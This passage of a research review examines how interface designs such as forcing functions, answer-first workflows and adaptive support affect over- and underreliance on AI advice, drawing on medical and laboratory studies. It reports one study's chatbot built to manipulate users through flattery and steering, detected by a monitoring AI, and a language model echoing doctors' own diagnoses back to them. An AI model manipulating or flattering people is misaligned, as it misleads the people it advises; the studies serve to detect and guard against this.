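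These approximate figures suggest that forcing made people better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more reluctant to follow the AI. With simple explanations, people accepted right recommendations 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With forcing, the gap was about 19 points. The AI was right so often that this improvement barely affected overall accuracy.

All five designs with AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the forcing functions made people read the explanations more critically, as the researchers intended, or would have worked just as well without them.

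The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But judging by the published counts, only about 44 people used each AI design, and each person saw three AI errors with it. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference between waiting and answering first, so a designer can't use it to choose between them.

Participants also had little reason to be careful. They earned a flat $2.50, and only the top performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus. Professionals with more at stake may think more carefully about advice even without a forcing function.

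People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, but those differences were not significant. The evidence is therefore mixed for the researchers' claim that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

Comparing individuals gives stronger evidence. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and people who found the task harder did better. This pattern may have little to do with the designs, since people who trusted the AI more also followed more of its errors in the hotel-review experiment, where nobody was interrupted.

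### People who enjoy thinking and people who don't

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) with four questionnaire items and split participants into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. They wanted to check whether forcing functions mostly helped people who were already doing well.

| | High scorers, simple | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, simple | Low scorers, forcing |
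|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it recommended | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| All meals: both choices right | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

The researchers conclude that forcing helped high scorers more, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing made high scorers 21 points more likely to remove the right ingredient and low scorers 17 points more likely, and both gains were significant. On the other two measures of how people handled AI errors, only high scorers improved significantly. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain the gap between them on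 every measure.

Low scorers followed the AI's errors less often than high scorers did, though they were no better at spotting them. With simple explanations, low scorers picked a wrong ingredient other than the one the AI recommended 38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers.

Only high scorers trusted and liked the AI significantly less with forcing. Low scorers' ratings barely changed, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit them, but did not test this.

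In a later study, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026), people low in need for cognition rarely asked for optional advice, while people high in it asked more than twice as often. A radiologist who never asks for advice avoids the AI's errors but also misses its correct answers.

### Partial explanations

A designer can also make people think by leaving something for them to work out. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in two studies (*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

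People relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and full explanations reduced that reliance further. Unlike the meal experiment, these studies included a recommendation-only condition, so the benefit over no explanation is clearer. If people benefited mainly from filling in the missing parts, partial explanations should have worked best. Both tasks probably let people check an explanation directly, as the mazes did, and removing part of it would make that harder. People high in need for cognition again benefited more from the explanations.

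### Questions people must answer

Forcing functions may be more useful when an AI produces a long document, because people have more to check and are more likely to skim. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, people saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

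After giving a first opinion, some participants had to state what was assumed in at least one step of the AI's plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

People who answered the assumptions question missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The study therefore does not establish whether asking a question is better than asking none, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer.

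A second analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks. According to the paper, it showed that the assumptions question made feedback *less* accurate than no question did. But compared with the raw results, this analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and makes tasks with errors look easier rather than harder. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model predicted inaccurate feedback and the researchers read its results as if it predicted accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question made feedback more accurate.

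Interviews with another 12 people showed that the questions led participants back to steps in the plan they had skipped and to source documents they had barely read. Some found the what-if question tiring, and one said it "interrupted my thought process". In the main experiment, people rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but answering both did not make them significantly better at finding errors.

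A warning may work better if people don't have to reply to it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten points, for example by flattering them or favouring one hotel. For some participants, a second AI monitored the conversation and made an animated dog bark when it detected manipulation.

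| | Went along with manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly. The researchers had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best, but they found no evidence that it added anything. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the reply made the warning less effective. Both warnings told people that something was wrong, unlike a pause or a general question. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they do not show whether people also became more suspicious of good ones.

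Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from 2023. Danry and colleagues found that people judged the logic of statements better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its view. Phrasing advice as a question takes less of a radiologist's time than asking her to write a reply.

### When thinking harder does not help

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a *Scientific Reports* article in which Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing interventions on 373 people. The participants judged the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with advice from a biased AI. None of the interventions reduced the bias that the advice introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

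The type of error may be part of the reason. In the meal experiment, someone who looked again could see the rice that the AI had missed. A single biased recommendation can look defensible because bias against a group shows up across many cases. Pausing over that recommendation gives the person time to think but no new evidence that it is wrong.

Changing the form of the advice worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but when a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same kind of AI only flagged a description of the situation.

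These two experiments suggest that a designer should first ask what the person could discover by thinking longer, though they are not a direct comparison and a flag would not necessarily help with other kinds of error. An interruption might help a radiologist find a sign on an X-ray that the AI missed. But if the AI's error comes from something that isn't on the image or in the patient's record, she will probably reach the same answer more slowly.

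### Choosing the support case by case

Cognitive forcing takes extra time in every case but can only prevent an error when the AI is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos therefore proposed using it only where it was likely to change the decision. Five years later, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that chooses among four types of support for each decision, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and advice on request.

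The system uses *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns which actions lead to the best results over time:

1. The researchers collected data from 142 people who chose exercises for fictional clients, with the type of support varying at random.
2. They described each decision by factors such as how certain the AI was, an estimate of what the person knew, and the person's need for cognition.
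3. The software estimated how much each type of support would improve results in each situation, counting its effect on later decisions as well as the current one.
4. For new participants, it chose the type of support with the highest estimate.

The researchers could inspect the resulting rules before anyone used them, which is safer than letting software experiment on real decisions. They then tested the rules in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people with support chosen for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people with any other kind of support. They also achieved complementary performance.

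This is stronger evidence for adaptive support than the meal experiment is for any fixed form of forcing, because accuracy improved across all decisions and the result held in a second, larger sample. However, it shows that choosing between forms of support works, which doesn't establish that interruptions themselves help. Part of the gain could come from a simple rule, such as hiding the recommendation when the AI is unsure. The study compared adaptive support with fixed designs, random support and support chosen for a different goal, so it doesn't show how much such a rule would achieve alone.

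The researchers also trained a version to help people learn the task. It produced significantly more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition. A hospital can't assume that a system chosen for accuracy will also help its radiologists keep their skills.

Adaptive support also needs data on how the hospital's own staff respond to each form of support. To collect it, the hospital would have to vary the support at random during real work or in a realistic trial. Few departments would give every radiologist a personality questionnaire, but they could choose the form of support based on the AI's confidence instead.

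### Repetition and time pressure

People may stop paying attention to an interruption after seeing it many times. The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes on average, and the writing experiment took about an hour. Both were too short to show whether forcing still works after months of use, when a radiologist has seen the same question a thousand times.

The closest evidence comes from computer security warnings. Vance and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study how people respond to repeated warnings. People paid less attention over time, but varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. Varying the appearance will presumably help less when a pop-up is nearly always irrelevant, because ignoring it is then a sensible habit.

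Timing also affects whether people heed a message. Jenkins and colleagues, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that people often disregard a message that interrupts them during a task, because it competes with the task for their attention. They did so much less when the message appeared at a less demanding moment. For a radiologist, that might be after she has finished examining the image and before she starts writing the report.

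*Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Someone tired of interruptions may accept recommendations just to make the interruptions stop.

Time pressure makes cognitive forcing functions harder to use. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of emergency room doctors, who need AI support that makes them both faster and more accurate. A compulsory wait slows them down. A 30-second wait on each of 100 X-rays would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, and she might make up the time by looking less carefully at the images.

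### Which cases should trigger an interruption

An interruption improves accuracy only if it prevents more errors than it causes. Let *P* be the AI's accuracy in the cases that trigger it, *g* the gain in people's accuracy where the AI is wrong, and *l* the loss where the AI is right. The interruption is worthwhile if

(1 − *P*) × *g* > *P* × *l*.

In the meal experiment, *g* was 19 points and *l* was roughly 5 when people picked the ingredient to remove. At those rates, forcing helps if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time. That is close to the threshold, which is consistent with the negligible change in overall accuracy. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, interrupting every case would do more harm than good.

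Interrupting people only when the AI has low confidence may work better than interrupting them every time. In the beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews, but on only 18 of the 25 with low confidence. If people responded as they did in the meal experiment, interrupting all 50 reviews would lose about 0.6 right answers, while interrupting only those 25 would gain about 0.4. That gain is tiny and both tasks were artificial, so a designer would need to measure *g* and *l* with the display's actual users. If one kind of error does more harm, the designer should weight the two sides of the formula accordingly.

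A trigger based on low confidence misses the errors the AI makes with high confidence. A list of situations where the AI has often been wrong, such as X-rays of leaning patients, could catch some of those errors.

In a two-step workflow, the software can also tell when the person disagrees with the AI, and it could interrupt only then. The obvious choice is to interrupt people who are about to switch to the AI's answer, but this makes accepting the advice slower than rejecting it. In the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, people already rejected far too much right advice, and this design could make them reject more. It would be fairer to ask the same question of everyone who disagrees, whichever answer they are about to choose:

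> What on this image would be hard to explain if your final answer were wrong?

### How long it should last

None of these experiments compared interruptions of different lengths. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait and two other designs worked about equally well, as far as the researchers could tell. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause reduced overreliance among people with high trust in the AI. A designer could reasonably start with ten seconds in selected cases and lengthen the pause only if the extra time prevents more errors in a trial.

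The person also needs something useful to do during the pause. In the meal experiment, people could study the photograph before the recommendation appeared, and the researchers expected them to form their own view. A pause is less likely to help if it hides the X-ray or begins after the radiologist has made up her mind. The display should also give the true reason for the delay. The message in the experiment suggested that the AI was working, which would be dishonest in a hospital if the recommendation was already available.

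### How to see that people are clicking through

The software can record how long people take to dismiss each interruption. If the typical time falls over several weeks until it is barely long enough to read the question, people have probably stopped reading it. Choosing the same option every time, or pasting the same sentence into a text box, is another sign of this. Timing doesn't help with a fixed pause, because everyone has to wait and some people will spend the pause looking at their phones.

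A radiologist who responds quickly may have considered the question before it appeared, so checking whether interruptions still change decisions is more informative than measuring response time. The software can leave out a random share of the interruptions, and the hospital can compare cases with and without them once the diagnoses are known. If the interruptions change neither how often people accept right recommendations nor how often they accept wrong ones, they are only slowing people down.

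AI errors are rare, so one department may need many months to collect enough of them. The department can check sooner by having staff review past X-rays with known diagnoses, including some the AI got wrong, soon after it introduces the interruption and again a few months later. Nobody's treatment depends on the answers, so the set can contain far more AI errors than a normal day would. Staff will know they are being tested and may take more care than usual, so if they still click through the interruptions, the designer should remove or replace them.

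## Whether the person should decide before seeing the recommendation

Asking a radiologist for her own answer first is the simplest way to make her think before she accepts a recommendation. This two-step workflow also gives the hospital a record of every disagreement. The meal experiment could not separate the effect of asking first from the effects of the other forcing functions, so the evidence has to come from studies that directly compared asking first with showing the recommendation from the start.

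### Anchoring and commitment

*Anchoring* means starting from a number or answer one has just seen and adjusting too little. Collins (2025) gives a standard demonstration in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* Half of an audience is asked whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died, and the other half is asked the same question with 75. The people who heard 45 tend to guess a lower age of death. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 82%" before studying the X-ray may likewise start from pneumonia and look for signs that fit.

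The comparison is imperfect because the ages in the Elvis question contain almost no information, while a good AI's recommendation contains a lot. If people agree with the AI more when they see its answer first, they may be using good evidence. Their increased agreement is a bias only if they give the answer more weight than it deserves.

Answering first prevents this kind of anchoring but commits people to their own answer. Once the radiologist has recorded "no pneumonia", switching means reopening a finished case and admitting a mistake. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when reversals led to better results. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch. So answering first could reduce overreliance, increase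 underreliance, or do both.

### Predictions about defendants and borrowers

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited online workers for two tasks. In one, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial, and in the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases under one of six conditions, three of which are relevant here: no algorithm, the algorithm's percentage shown from the start, and a two-step workflow.

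The score for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.75.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Two-step: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Two-step: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
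| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both tasks, the two-step group was the most accurate of the groups that included people. Its advantage over people who saw the algorithm's estimate immediately was statistically significant but very small.

People in the two-step group made a first estimate for each case before seeing the algorithm's figure for it. Around 70% of their gain over people without the algorithm was already present in these first estimates. Green and Chen suggest that they had learned from the algorithm's figures for earlier cases. An experienced radiologist would probably have less to learn this way.

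People who answered first (the two-step group) do not seem to have followed the algorithm less. Across the conditions, groups that matched its figure more often tended to score higher, and the two-step group scored highest. They also did not become better at judging the algorithm, since how much they relied on it was not detectably related to how good its estimate was in each case.

Answering before seeing the algorithm's estimate reduced racial bias in how people adjusted it. Among people who saw the estimate immediately, adjustments were 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. Among those who answered first, the difference was 0.6 points.

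### X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists on their usual work, asking them to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. The researchers counted the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as correct, and the AI matched it 94% of the time.

| | One-step | Two-step |
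|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right (clear-cut findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding as absent would have scored 93%, better than either group.

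The two-step group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. It revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, a far lower rate than in the data Berger and colleagues pooled. Having already committed to an answer may explain part of the difference, but these were also professionals with good reason to trust their own reading, and going back over 33 findings is tedious.

The two-step group also seems to have taken disagreement with the AI less seriously. When radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the two-step group said they would ask a colleague in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the one-step group. These figures are uncertain because the groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

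The extra step of deciding first made little difference for critical findings, where mistakes are most dangerous. When the AI flagged a critical finding, 67% of one-step answers and 65% of two-step answers marked it as present. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings whichever workflow they used.

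### Doctors working with a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation with deciding after, in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they gave possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4, now an old model, with instructions for collaborating with a doctor.

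In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before they answered. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary medical references, pasted their answers into the chat, and could then revise them. The AI also compared its analysis with the doctor's in a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, who had suggested it (the doctor, the AI or both), and a short critique. This table appeared automatically for the AI-second group but was optional for the AI-first group, so the groups differed in more than the order.

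The 2026 journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gives these average scores:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors using the AI in either order scored higher than those using ordinary references. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI-second doctors still benefited on these items. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

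The order also affected the AI's answers. The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently, but in the AI-second group the doctor's answer was already in the chat. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may mistake them for independent confirmation.

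A designer can prevent this by having the software generate the AI's answer from the case alone and store it, then compare it with the doctor's in a separate step. Otherwise, the two-step workflow hides some of the disagreements it is supposed to reveal.

### Overreliance against underreliance

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which the diagnosis trial did not do. In one of the paper's experiments, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

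The researchers conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance. Their figures for this experiment show the opposite once they include every final answer:

| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown at once | Answer first, AI shown only if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| AI wrong, person's final answer wrong | 2.12% | 2.82% |
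| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The researchers reported overreliance of only 0.9% in the answer-first condition because they left out cases where the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI. Including those cases, another 1.92% of decisions, brings the total to 2.82%. This total is the fairer comparison with the 2.12% in the one-step condition, which includes mistakes people would have made unaided. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

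So answering first made the radiologists follow the AI less and the face matchers follow it more. In neither study did it make people better at telling right answers from wrong. Applying the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory to all final answers gives about 2.1 for the one-step workflow and 2.0 for the two-step workflow in both studies. (These values are much higher than those for switching because they include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway.)

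The results may differ in direction because the displays differed. The face matchers saw one answer at a time, and only when it contradicted their own, which is harder to ignore than a panel of 33 findings.

Having people work through intermediate steps as well does not remove the problem. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that this could help on difficult tasks when the advice was misleading, but people who made a mistake at an intermediate step could then reject correct advice.

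### Recording confidence with the first answer

The software can also ask how sure the person is. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and then made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

The ratings distinguish a firm disagreement from a hesitant one, so the software could ask for a second look only when the radiologist is unsure and the AI is confident. They can also show when the AI has affected her judgment without changing her diagnosis, as when her confidence rises from 4 to 6 after the AI agrees with her.

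People often overrate their own judgment, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). A hospital should check how often its radiologists are right at each confidence level before it uses their confidence ratings to make any decisions.

### Showing the AI's answer only when it differs

People rarely abandon an answer that the AI agrees with. Spillner and colleagues saw this in 0.68% of cases, so hiding the AI's agreement prevents almost no corrections, and it saves reading time. However, people who know that agreement is hidden can infer it from the absence of a message, and may become just as overconfident as if they had been shown it.

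A German breast screening programme has used a one-sided version of this design. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with the AI.

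Radiologists saw the alert in 0.9% of examinations and accepted it in 1,077 of 2,233 cases. Of the women in those 1,077 cases, 204 had breast cancer, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. In Germany, a second radiologist reads each mammogram and might have caught some of these cancers without the alert. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert and 30 seconds for those the AI had not classified either way, but so few examinations had alerts that the extra time was small in total.

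Readers decided before seeing the AI's assessment in only part of the workflow, because the AI also labelled many examinations as normal before anyone read them. No alert appears when a reader finds an examination suspicious but the AI considers it normal, which makes sense when a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary check.

Neither version catches errors that the person and the AI share, which made up 28% of the remaining errors in the face-matching experiment.

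### Sending disagreements to a second person

Another option is to have a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decide each case where the first person and the AI disagree, so the first person is not asked to reconsider. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure on ten datasets, and it was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

The gain depends on the AI usually being right and on people being able to do the task. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. On the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than guessing, the procedure did worse than AI advice with an explanation.

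The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital could assign these cases to its most experienced radiologists, since the procedure worked much better when the second person was highly skilled. That would be expensive for routine X-rays but reasonable where a mistake would be serious.

### When the extra step is worth its time

Deciding first may add less time than it seems to. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both workflows, though those who answered first felt that the AI helped their speed less. In the diagnosis trial, the AI-second doctors averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first doctors 631, which was not a significant difference. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. If someone has to examine the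 case fully anyway, recording an answer adds only a few clicks.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. On clear-cut findings, radiologists who answered before seeing the recommendation were 4 points more accurate where the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate where it was right. At those rates, answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one. The estimates are too imprecise to use two-thirds as a cutoff, but the extra step is harder to justify when the AI is very accurate.

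Kokje and colleagues recommend delayed advice for high-risk decisions such as passport control, and immediate advice where time matters more. They also warn that underreliance is the greater concern when an algorithm is far better than people, as face-matching algorithms often are. This warning conflicts with their recommendation for passport control. A designer has to compare overreliance and underreliance by how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

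Deciding before seeing the recommendation is most useful when people have information the AI lacks, such as a patient's history, and when staff still need to practise the skill. It is hard to justify when people can barely do the task unaided. A hospital that is unsure could have staff decide first in a randomly chosen tenth of cases. This would give it a record of their first answers and a fair comparison with showing the recommendation immediately, with much less extra work than adding the step to every case.

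### What a log of first answers can show

The log should store the first answer, the AI's answer and version, the final answer, and the time spent on each step. Once the true diagnoses are known, the hospital can calculate how often its staff switch to right and wrong recommendations. It can also follow changes over time:

- If staff switch to wrong recommendations more often, overreliance may be growing.
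- If first answers become less accurate on comparable cases, staff may be losing skill or no longer trying before they see the AI's answer. First answers that take only a second or two suggest the latter.
- If disagreements suddenly become more common, the AI, the equipment or the mix of patients may have changed.
- If the AI is right in fewer disagreements than before, encouraging staff to follow it may now do harm.

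These figures can mislead if the hospital learns the true diagnosis mainly when someone suspects a disease. When the radiologist and the AI both miss a pneumonia, the patient may go home without further tests, and the log records only that the two agreed. The hospital therefore needs independent experts to review a random sample of cases where the radiologist and the AI gave the same answer.

Staff also need to know who will read the log. If managers use it to rank people by how often their first answers were wrong, a radiologist has a reason to record vague first answers or to defend a bad one.

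## Evidence from doctors and other clinicians

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. A doctor knows far more about her patients' diseases than those volunteers knew about hotel reviews or mazes, and her mistakes can injure someone. Her knowledge could help her catch a wrong recommendation, but could also make her too quick to dismiss a correct one.

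### Explanations that reveal a biased AI

In the main early trial, published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions, and the researchers had deliberately biased the AI in three of those six. About half the clinicians also saw explanations overlaid on the X-ray.

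Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased AI's overlays highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even so, the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a gain that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so explanations may have helped somewhat but did not undo the harm.

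Fok and Weld pointed out that a doctor who spots a bad reason must still make the diagnosis herself. But if the clinicians had discarded the AI's answer and started again, they should have been right about 73% of the time, and they were right less often. Either many of them did not notice what the overlay marked, or the prediction influenced them anyway.

On these figures, an AI without explanations would make clinicians less accurate overall if its bias affected more than about a fifth of patients. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third, but this difference is uncertain because the benefit of explanations is uncertain.

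In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors made prescribing decisions before and after seeing safe or unsafe AI recommendations. In an earlier version of the work, Nagendran and Festor concluded that doctors responded differently to safe and unsafe advice, but that explanations did not protect them from unsafe advice. The doctors' reports of how they used the AI were also a poor guide to what they did.

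The form of a written explanation may matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which a language model advised radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A *differential diagnosis*, a list of possible conditions, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Such a list looks balanced because it names several options, but it gives the reader little to check unless it includes the evidence against each one.

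### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors can also find out that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether they do. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

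The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It was moderately effective in the first experiment and did nothing in the second. Afterwards, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
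| Treated, if labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, if labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, less sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. At these treatment rates, about 48% of those patients would recover, compared with 65% of the others.

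Following the labels also kept physicians from seeing evidence against the labels. A typical physician in the first experiment treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving three untreated for comparison.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more favourable interpretation. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease. Each physician also had data on only 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other. With groups that small, recovery rates would often differ by about 14 points by chance, so no single physician could rule out a moderate real difference between the groups.

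This excuse is weaker for the second experiment, where physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw them recover as often as the treated ones, and still rated the drug at 47. But the AI may have contributed little to that error, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group of physicians working without labels. The labels can explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but not why physicians believed the drug worked at all.

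The physicians did about as badly as laypeople had in an earlier version of the task, and in the mental health emergency study, clinicians were as vulnerable to biased recommendations as laypeople were. In the first experiment, physicians' views of the AI's reliability did not predict how often they treated either group. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors to notice from experience that an AI is failing for some group of patients. It has to count the outcomes itself, and could show doctors the results as a local record of the AI's reliability.

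### Advice that contradicts a clinician's own diagnosis

The physicians in those experiments had no opinion about a patient before they saw the label. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students had already formed an opinion when they saw the AI's advice. They read descriptions of patients and received assessments and triage advice (how urgently each patient needed care, and what kind) from a mock AI. They trusted the advice more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their initial diagnosis.

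The result for trust matters more in practice than the result for acceptance. If clinicians judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, they will trust it least in the cases where it could correct them.

Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them, like the self-rated financial experts in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment. Bashkirova and Krpan see a benefit in this, because sceptical practitioners could correct a faulty AI. But the same scepticism would also stop biased practitioners from accepting a good AI's corrections.

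### When rejecting good advice does more harm

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Relying too little on the AI harmed their diagnoses more than relying on it too much, and was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

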